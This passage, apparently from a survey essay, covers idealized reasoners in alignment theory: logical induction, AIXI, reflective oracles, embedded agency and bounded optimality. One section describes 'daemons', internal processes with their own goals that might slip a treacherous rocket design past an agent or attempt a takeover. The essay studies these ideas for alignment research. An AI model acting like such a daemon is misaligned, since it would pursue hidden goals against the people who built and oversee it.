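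The proof also rules out any plan that requires running the omniscient agent. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A computer might be able to do that, but it could not simulate people who had drawn every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

### Weaker standards for limited reasoners

The usual betting argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that lose money in every logically possible world. Hacking counted only the worlds that the bettor hasn't ruled out. Suppose the digit in Savage's bet is 7, and a woman who hasn't computed it pays 9 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the digit is 3. Her ticket loses in every logically possible world, so she is irrational by the usual standard. By Hacking's standard, this bet doesn't make her irrational, because she hasn't ruled out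 a 3. She has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one.

Learning a logical fact then works much like learning an empirical one. If she discovers that the digit is odd, she rules out five of the ten possibilities and gives each of the others a probability of one fifth. A program could meet this standard, but so could someone who was 99 percent sure, for no reason, that the digit was 3. *Logical Induction* points out that relaxing the rules until somebody finds a proof doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before then.

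Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) used a similar idea to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory of gravity accounted for it. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that Bayesians can't explain why this counted in the theory's favour, because updating on evidence that already has a probability of 1 changes nothing.

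Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory implied the evidence. A logically omniscient scientist would have known this as soon as she thought of the theory. To allow for the discovery, Garber treats "the theory implies the evidence" as a basic statement with no internal structure, which frees it to have a probability between 0 and 1. He adds the requirement that anyone certain both of A and that A implies B must also be certain of B. In his numerical example, the evidence is certain from the start, and the other probabilities are as follows:

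| | Theory implies evidence | Theory doesn't imply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory starts with a probability of 0.4. When the agent learns that the theory implies the evidence, it eliminates the right-hand column, and the theory's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Garber proved that suitable probabilities exist in a wide range of cases, but not that scientists have them. If the top row were 0.16 and 0.24 and the bottom row 0.24 and 0.36, the same discovery would leave the theory's probability at 0.4. Garber accepted that one would have to study the history of each case to find out which probabilities the scientists had.

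He compared his version of Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator rather than a scientific robot with a language for everything. Its user must still recognize every tautology built from the statements she has entered. Truth tables can identify these tautologies, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply. However, a table for thirty basic statements has more than a billion rows.

Logicians who study knowledge face the same problem, which Jaakko Hintikka identified in 1962, according to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026). In the standard models, a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with her information, so she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Hintikka later proposed adding impossible worlds, which contain contradictions too well hidden for her to notice. If she can't rule out an impossible world where the digit is 3, she doesn't know that the digit is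 7.

Deciding which impossible worlds to include is hard. If we include all of them, the agent may know A and know that A implies B without knowing B, and the model no longer describes a reasoner. If we exclude every world that breaks a simple rule of inference, the agent knows the immediate consequences of what it knows, then the immediate consequences of those, and so on until it is logically omniscient again. Mercier and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an agent that has learned A and learned that A implies B can conclude B, but still has to discover which statements imply which others.

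One can also keep omniscience as an ideal that nobody has to reach. The impossibility proof does not refute this defence, because probabilities that meet the ideal exist mathematically even though no program can compute them. Garber considered a version in which a rational person only has to become as coherent as she can. He objected that we could then say very little about her beliefs at any given time, since the theorems of probability would apply to her only at the end of inquiry.

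### How logical induction works

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes how a limited reasoner's probabilities should develop before the end of inquiry. It keeps the betting argument but limits how much computation the people betting against the reasoner can use. The method resembles a stock market:

1. A slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
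2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence. A share pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 percent.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and a small change in price can change its trades only slightly.
4. Every day, we work out what a trader's holdings would be worth in each world that the published theorems haven't ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values can rise without limit but never fall below some fixed loss.
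5. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and the proof appeared on day 10. A trader who bought one share a day would risk at most $5 before the proof appeared. After that, every share would be worth a dollar, and she would gain 50 cents on each new one she bought. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is proved, they are worth at least $10 in every world still consistent with what has been proved.

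The main theorem is that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion. Because trades change smoothly with prices, any trader has some prices at which it would make no trades. Each day, the algorithm merges more traders into one large trader and searches for prices that leave it with almost nothing to gain.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the rules of probability and give every theorem a value of 1, so they are logically omniscient. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because a program can compute the prices for any given day but not the limiting prices.

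A simple program can become certain of every theorem in the limit by assigning each sentence probability 0 and raising it to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors do better because they can learn a pattern before the proofs arrive. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though there is no general proof of this. For each input n, the statement that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 is quick to write down but may take centuries to check. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth statement on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

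### A distant digit of π

Savage's bettor gave each value of an uncomputed digit a probability of one tenth, and logical induction gives a reason for this. The positions on a list of digits of π can become remote so quickly that nobody could compute the nth digit on the list by day n. If the market keeps pricing the sentence "this digit is a 7" at 25 cents for such a list, a trader can sell a share in each sentence. About one digit in ten turns out to be a 7 and costs her a dollar, so she makes 15 cents a share on average. If the price were 4 cents, she could buy instead and make 6 cents a share. She has to keep her stakes small and wait for old bets to pay out before making many new ones, so that her possible losses stay bounded, but this only slows her down. The price must approach 10 cents to keep her from profiting forever.

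The calculation assumes that a tenth of the listed digits are sevens and that no trader can quickly pick out a group in which sevens are more or less common. If a fast method showed that sevens made up a fifth of the digits at every second place on the list, the prices for those digits would have to approach 20 cents. Once the slow process publishes a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves towards $0 or $1.

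These results describe what happens as n grows. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices for new digits stay within it, but the theorem puts no limit on how late that day may be. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. So the theory doesn't guarantee Savage's bettor a sensible price for her particular digit.

The algorithm is also very slow. It doesn't choose which questions to spend computation on, so it can't help someone who needs the digit by Friday decide whether to start computing it. *Logical Induction* calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and a shorter presentation of the method, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls it a "partial solution". Some of its other limits are unavoidable. No computable method can have beliefs that are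 coherent in the limit and also satisfy Gaifman's condition, so a logical inductor may never approach certainty about a general claim even if every case of it is confirmed.

### Later work on logical uncertainty

A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this approach with heuristic estimators, which would base each estimate on arguments about the particular quantity. Such an estimator could give reasons for its estimate even in an unusual case with no track record, but the researchers are still working out how to define one.

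Mercier and colleagues connect their result with computable Bayesianism, which studies probabilities that a machine could use. As part of that work, Lopez-Wild published a computable version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in 2025. The original theorem derives expected utility from axioms about preferences.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) proposes using logical induction when programs can read one another's code. FairBot, for example, cooperates with another program only if it can prove, within a time limit, that the other will cooperate, so it can't act on strong but incomplete evidence. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the other program cooperates" and adjust it while the search for a proof continues. The program would also need a theory of action, because a probability of 60% doesn't determine whether to cooperate.

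### Daemons and the Neptune rocket

The conclusion of one alignment argument changes when the agent is no longer omniscient. The argument concerns daemons, which are processes with their own goals that arise inside a system searching for good solutions. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. Their rocket might reach Neptune but carry robots programmed to pursue the aliens' goals. It seems odd that an ideal agent would get a better rocket by thinking about aliens thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

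The post builds a small model using a hash function, which is easy to apply to a string of bits but hard to reverse. Each rocket design is a string. A rocket works if the hash of its design begins with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the design itself begins with a 1. The aliens know two working designs, one safe and one treacherous, and they send the treacherous one. The agent can quickly confirm that this rocket will work, but finding another working design would take about 2^100 guesses, or roughly 10^30. Suppose the agent values a working rocket at 10 and subtracts 1 if it is treacherous. The aliens' design is then worth 9, and refusing it is worth almost nothing, so the agent builds it.

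A logically omniscient agent would get the full 10. The definition of the hash function determines which designs work, so this agent would already know a safe one and could ignore the aliens. But a very capable agent may still be unable to make 10^30 guesses, so this doesn't show that daemons won't be a problem for sufficiently capable agents.

Omniscience is a misleading idealization here, but not a contradictory one. The problem comes from the length of the search, not from the proof about arithmetic, since a finite search could answer every question the agent has about these designs. If a working rocket needed only ten zeros, the agent could find its own safe design in about a thousand attempts, and assuming omniscience would do no harm.

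Logical inductors have a version of this problem. A trader may have computed a result that the market's prices don't yet reflect, and the result affects prices only through the trader's bets. The post suggests building a reasoner that uses every fact computed inside it, so that no part has information the whole lacks. That might be impossible if simulating agents with other goals is the fastest way to answer some questions. Someone discussing the post suspected that this requirement would also conflict with efficiency. For a problem of size 50, an exact method that takes 2^n steps needs about a quadrillion, while an approximate method that takes n² steps needs 2,500. The agent has a strong incentive to use the approximate method even if it doesn't fully understand the method and can't rule out a small bias.

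A reader of the follow-up post, *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, doubted that well-constructed minds develop sophisticated daemons, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. Another post, *Open question*, asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a given problem could contain a daemon. Suppose a daemon in the circuit reasons about whether to make good predictions and always decides that it should. Replacing that reasoning with the answer "yes" would give a smaller circuit that works just as well, so the original was not the smallest. The post offers this as an intuition to test and allows that the smallest circuits might contain daemons. Even a proof that they don't would not settle whether larger circuits do, since those have room for reasoning that the task doesn't need.

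## Proofs about agents that are part of their environment

Besides logical omniscience, many models of ideal agents assume that the agent is outside the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can alter it. Real people and machines are embedded agents, meaning they are physical parts of the world they reason about. If no embedded agent could be an ideal reasoner, then assuming that a future AI will be an ideal reasoner is contradictory, however powerful its hardware.

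### How AIXI chooses

The standard example of an ideal agent that acts from outside is AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has unlimited computation and exchanges messages with an unknown environment. In each round it sends an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by some final round, and chooses each action as follows:

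1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts.
2. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n, so short programs count for more.
3. It discards every program that would have answered its past actions with different percepts.
4. It uses the remaining weights to work out the expected reward of every possible plan, including plans that depend on later percepts, and takes the first action of the best one.

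The weighted combination of programs is called a mixture, written ξ. If h is the history so far and V(h) is the most reward AIXI can expect from then on, its rule is to pick the action a that gives the maximum in

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [reward in e + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over every percept e that might come next.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 percent. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives 0. Under the longer one, pressing left gives 0 and pressing right gives 10. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI presses right. If it gets no reward, it discards the longer program and presses left from then on.

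AIXI learns well if the program producing its percepts is among those it considers, an assumption called realizability. If that program is deterministic and 100 bits long, the mixture always gives the percepts so far a probability of at least 2^−100. Every poor prediction lowers that probability, so AIXI can make only a limited number of them, however long it runs.

Without realizability, a Bayesian can become confident of something false. For example, an agent might consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result, she favours the first hypothesis by about 58 to 1. A later run of tails can make her just as sure of the second.

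### A world that contains another AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it. The world may also contain others as clever as she is.

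*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as a complete theory of AI that leaves only "pure computational questions". But AIXI, which has no computational limits, is itself incomputable and considers only computable environments. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore generally not among those the first can consider. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices, although one can do so for a version whose expected reward is nearly as high.

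More computing power doesn't remove the mismatch. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain why for Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses. To predict a program's next bit, the predictor must determine whether the program will ever output one. It could do this with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop. But the predictor would then be a machine with a halting oracle, and the oracle can't answer questions about such machines. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same obstruction recurs with any oracle whose answers are fixed. A stronger oracle makes the predictor stronger too, so the predictor still can't predict itself.

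Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies. In each round, each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Each AIXI faces an environment that includes the other. The game is still well defined, since each AIXI will show one side or the other, but the proof that AIXI learns to predict its environment no longer applies to either player.

The players also can't solve the problem by simulating each other. The first would have to simulate the second, who is simulating the first, and neither would ever finish. Nor is there any pair of definite choices that both could correctly predict and be content with:

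| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | Second would switch | First would switch |
| First shows tails | First would switch | Second would switch |

Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. A player has a grain of truth if she assigns positive probability to the strategies the others are using. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in the set they face. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Its set contains strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian's best response to this set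 is always in it. But if we add Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

### Four assumptions about the agent

The survey *Embedded Agency* divides the difficulties of being part of the world into four problem areas. Each drops an assumption that is true of Alexei and false of Emmy:

| Problem area | Assumption it drops | Difficulty that follows |
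|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The world takes the agent's action as an input and returns a result | The agent's choice is one more fact about the world, so it is unclear what "if I did something else" means |
| Embedded world-models | The agent can hold a full model of any world it might be in | The true world is not among its hypotheses |
| Robust delegation | The agent's goals and reasoning never change | It may have to trust a successor that is cleverer than it is |
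| Subsystem alignment | The agent is a single thing without parts | Its parts may work towards different goals |

The five-and-ten problem belongs to decision theory, the Löbian obstacle belongs to robust delegation, and daemons belong to subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these areas as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear whether the agent's decision controls one body or several.

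The survey informally describes AIXI's shortcomings but doesn't prove that an AIXI-like agent must have them. Wyeth and Hutter later tried to prove this.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

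Ordinary AIXI considers programs that take its actions as inputs and return percepts. Joint AIXI considers programs that generate the whole record of alternating actions and percepts. It finds the probability of the next percept by dividing the probability of the record including that percept by the probability of the record without it.

Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it considers two programs equally probable, then takes an action to which the first assigned a 90 percent chance and the second 30 percent. It now considers the first program three times as probable as the second, and changes its predictions about the next percept to match.

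Joint AIXI is still uncomputable, so its actions may follow a pattern that none of its programs could produce. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about these actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, every action is 0 or 1, and every percept is a reward equal to the action just taken. A person would spot this rule within a few rounds, but their proof shows that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns it.

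The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. An adversary chooses the other bits based on the predictor's probabilities, and can make the predictor infinitely often give the repeated bit a probability at least some fixed amount below 1. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the bits the adversary chooses are the actions and the repeated bits are the percepts.

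These shortfalls accumulate. If joint AIXI gives the correct percept a probability of 0.9 on each of ten occasions, it gives all ten together a probability of about 0.35, and a hundred such percepts a probability of about 0.00003. Wyeth and Hutter showed that on the bad sequence, the probability joint AIXI gives the whole series of percepts falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number because the copying rule is one of the programs it considers and has a fixed weight.

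Normalizing joint AIXI's predictions is a small change that repairs this failure. Some programs stop or run forever without producing another bit, so the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Normalizing means dividing both by their total. If the correct percept has a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, normalizing raises the correct percept's probability to 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter proved that after normalization, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that a program can compute, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

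This also explains the failure on the bad sequence. Normalizing can bring the correct percept's probability close to 1 only if the wrong percept's probability is tiny by comparison, so most of the missing probability must belong to programs that produce no further output. Joint AIXI keeps assigning non-negligible probability to the record ending at the next step, but it doesn't come to expect the wrong reward.

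The repair doesn't guarantee how fast joint AIXI learns, and nobody has proved that it works in environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter thought it probably wouldn't extend to those environments.

The negative result is also limited, because it depends on an adversary. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. So they showed that an agent which models itself is not guaranteed to learn, but not that it must fail.

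### Reflective oracles

An agent can predict other agents as powerful as itself if it and its hypotheses have the same computing power. Reflective oracles make this possible. A reflective oracle answers questions like "does machine M output 1 with probability above p?", where M can consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

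Consider a machine that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite:

1. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in this case, so there is no contradiction.

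If M might run forever, its probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1, and the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output.

The third case is also the solution to matching pennies. If each player expects the other to show heads half the time, heads and tails are equally good choices, so each may choose at random. This matches what the other player expects. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* explains that agents with a reflective oracle treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment. When they interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. Any randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

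A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider worlds containing other agents like itself. Leike and colleagues used this to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large set of strategies. The set contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesians who are unsure which strategies in it they face.

They also showed that a program can approximate a reflective oracle in the limit. The program makes a table of rough answers to the first k questions and checks it by running the machines for k steps. It then lengthens the table and makes the answers more precise, revising earlier choices when it finds an inconsistency. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but nobody can tell when an answer has become final.

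All the agents have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe the oracle as choosing a solution that everyone knows. Matching pennies has only one solution, but two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and they are safe only if they expect the same solution. A shared oracle can select one for both drivers, while two machines running different approximations of the oracle might select different ones.

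### What a reflective agent can learn

Reflective agents may still learn badly if they start with strange beliefs. Leike and colleagues describe two such agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it is nearly sure that if it ever plays tails, it will never get a reward again. Always playing heads earns it some reward, so it never tests this belief.

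Being embedded doesn't cause this problem, since ordinary AIXI can have it without being part of its environment. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that an unlucky choice of programming language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, because the language determines which programs are short and therefore probable.

More exploration helps, as in Thompson sampling, where an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved that agents using this method with a reflective oracle eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, even when they don't know the game. Wyeth and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary Bayesian players, provided they know the game and repeat it indefinitely.

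A reflective oracle also removes the failure that Wyeth and Hutter found. Kusum proved that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction learns rules like "each percept copies the last action" whatever the other bits are, and also learns rules involving chance. It is still an open question whether the ordinary predictor, once normalized, can learn rules involving chance.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and otherwise copies the predictor's probabilities. With a reflective oracle, the predictor already considers this hypothesis, so it can't do much worse than the hypothesis over the long run. The proof also limits the expected number of errors. If the description of the rule and a constant that depends on the predictor total 100 bits, we should expect at most about 3,500 predictions to miss the permitted probability by more than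 0.1.

Kusum's rules may leave part of the world undescribed. For example, a rule could put the chance of rain on cloudy days between 20 and 40 percent without covering other days. Vanessa Kosoy represents such an incomplete model as the set of all probability distributions that fit it. Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that Kosoy helped to found, builds a theory of learning and choice on such sets. It offers another way to relax realizability, because an agent can hold a true hypothesis about part of the world without having one about all of it. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers it a promising approach for agents with limited computation, because its aim is to design algorithms with provable guarantees instead of assigning a probability to every unfinished calculation.

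### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. For each available action, the agent estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Self-prediction lets an agent learn about its own faults. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its actions. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn to avoid the rooms.

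But an agent that predicts its actions may distrust itself without good reason. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent could leave its island by jumping into the sea and swimming to a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose the better island is worth 10, staying put is worth 5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 40 percent chance of choosing to swim, jumping has an expected value of 4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

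Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Wyeth found that the proof relies on two questionable assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own behaviour is among the strategies it considers, and the proof gives no example where this is true. The second is a technical assumption about actions the agent doesn't take, which amounts to assuming that the agent already knows what it would do after taking them. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent nearly certain that it will act sensibly in the future will act almost optimally, but has since marked that theorem as broken.

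Other researchers have repaired much of the original argument. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a version of Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about itself. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved that a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random becomes nearly optimal without the assumption about untaken actions, as long as it has a grain of truth. They proved the same for a new agent that predicts its future reward without modeling the environment.

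However, their standard of optimality is easy to meet, because it compares the agent with the best that any agent could do from its current position. An agent that jumps into the sea meets this standard once it has drowned, because no agent could do better from there. Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it models its own behaviour without modelling itself as part of the world.

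### Agents that model a whole universe

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the separation between agent and environment. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes an entire universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Like joint AIXI, the agent treats its own actions as evidence, but unlike in joint AIXI, a reflective oracle ensures that the true universe is among its hypotheses.

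One consequence is that whether an agent cooperates with a copy of itself can depend on whether it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Suppose two copies of an AI play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that is 90 percent sure its copy will do whatever it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it instead treats the copy's choice as independent, it defects, because defecting is better whatever the copy does.

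Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that favours short programs will tend to notice when agents resemble each other, because a universe with two similar agents can be described more briefly by using the same code for both. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others.

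Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should cooperate because its choice is evidence that another agent will cooperate too. Evidential decision theorists think it should, while causal decision theorists count only what the choice causes. MIRI's reflective agents use causal decision theory and would defect against their copies. Agents that follow either theory can model themselves and each other without contradiction, so consistency doesn't determine which theory an embedded agent should follow.

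### What unlimited computation still hides

The contradiction in AIXI's case comes from combining three assumptions: that the agent can learn any environment it may face, that it considers only computable environments, and that its environment may contain agents as capable as itself. Reflective oracles let us replace the second assumption and keep the other two. They also let two agents predict each other without contradiction, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions may choose at random. So the fact that an ideal reasoner would be part of the world it reasons about doesn't by itself show that such a reasoner is impossible.

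These agents still need unlimited computation, and so do the worlds they live in. Fallenstein and colleagues concede that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles" and add that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. Logical induction is one attempt to describe that kind of uncertainty. An agent inside a universe that a computer could simulate can't have more computing power than the universe does, so it is still contradictory to assume that such an agent has unlimited computation.

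We could instead treat reflective agents as the limit of faster and faster machines, but Wyeth warns that the limit may depend on how fast the agent's computing power grows relative to its environment's. In matching pennies, for example, a player who is always faster than her opponent might keep winning, while two equally fast players might approach an even split.

The assumption of unlimited computation also leaves out ordinary decisions about how to think. Wyeth points out that an agent like AIXI would have no use for a calculator or scrap paper. A theory of such agents therefore can't explain when a real agent should use either.

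## Bounded rationality and the cost of thinking

People need calculators and scrap paper because thinking takes time, and the world changes while they think. Economists had modelled firms and consumers as perfectly rational, which let them prove theorems about markets. The economist Herbert Simon objected that real firms and consumers have little time and limited ability to deliberate. He proposed studying bounded rationality instead, which means judging an agent's rationality relative to its limited time, memory and information.

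### Deciding how long to think

Simon's best-known alternative to optimizing is satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. Suppose Olga is selling her house. She gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from $200,000 to $300,000, and each week of waiting costs her $2,000. Her best policy is to take the first offer of at least $280,000. One offer in five is above $280,000, by $10,000 on average, so waiting another week would gain her $2,000 on average, which is what the week costs.

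Olga never has to compare all the offers she might get, but she does have to work out the aspiration level, which requires knowing the range of offers. If she doesn't know it, she could spend a week studying recent sales. She would also have to decide whether that week is worth $2,000, and she could spend a long or a short time on that decision too. Every decision about how long to deliberate takes some deliberation itself.

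In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), explain why this doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a chess program has one minute for each move. To be rational in Good's sense, it must examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it can find in that time. But working out which lines those are also takes computation, often more than the original problem does. Real chess programs decide where to look by rules of thumb, without optimizing that choice.

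An agent that had to find the best way of thinking before it did any thinking could never start. Assuming that an agent optimizes every decision by deliberating about it, including its decisions about how to deliberate, is therefore contradictory. A satisficer avoids this regress because at some point she doesn't optimize. For example, Olga might copy her neighbour's asking price and lower it if no offer comes close.

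### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's answer is bounded optimality, which asks for the best program instead of the best action or the best deliberation. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E, each with its own probability. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where the maximum is over all the programs that M can run. Slow thinking counts against a program automatically, because V depends on what happens in the world while the program is still thinking. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but ignores the clock will lose on time, and V records the loss.

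A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the highest expected score. Some agent therefore always meets the standard of bounded optimality, so the idealization can't be contradictory.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate it with a machine that reads addresses on letters and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. In a simplified example, it can use a quick method that takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.2, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, or a slow one that takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. A method that doesn't finish in time is worth nothing. The expected values are as follows:

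| Method | Next letter always comes after 8 seconds | Next letter comes at a random time within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Which method is best depends on the machine and the environment. The slow method is best when the letters come regularly, but when they come at random, it finishes only 30 percent of the time, and the medium method is better. On a machine twice as fast, the slow method would be best again, with 0.455 against 0.375.

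The designer has to do this optimizing. Once she has compared the methods, the sorter just runs the one she chose, without calculating what its work is worth or how long to think. This ends the regress for the machine, but the designer also has limited time. The computer scientist Das raises two problems for her. First, she has to decide which problems to expect, and a sorter she tuned for quiet afternoons might jam in December. Second, even once she has decided, finding the best program is usually intractable. Her one advantage over the machine is that she can deliberate once for millions of letters. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs only for very simple agents, so bounded optimality gives designers a consistent goal but not a general way to reach it.

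### People as efficient users of limited minds

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in what they call resource-rational analysis. They describe a problem the mind has to solve, assume a set of mental operations and their costs, work out the strategy that makes the best use of those operations, and compare it with what people do.

One application is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. Suppose a man's first guess is wrong by 16. Each adjustment halves his error, but he dislikes the effort it takes as much as he dislikes an error of 1.5. Three adjustments reduce the error to 8, then 4, then 2. A fourth would reduce it by only 1, so he stops. His answer is still biased towards his first guess, but he has made the best use of his effort. The model implies that people in a hurry should stop sooner and show more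 bias, which can be tested by experiment.

A psychologist who can choose the costs of thinking freely can make almost any mistake look optimal. The analysis explains a mistake only if there is separate evidence for those costs, such as how people respond to time pressure. Alignment researchers have the same problem when they try to infer what people want from imperfect choices.

### When getting closer to the ideal makes things worse

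In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. According to this theory of the second best, if nobody can meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting as many as possible can be a mistake.

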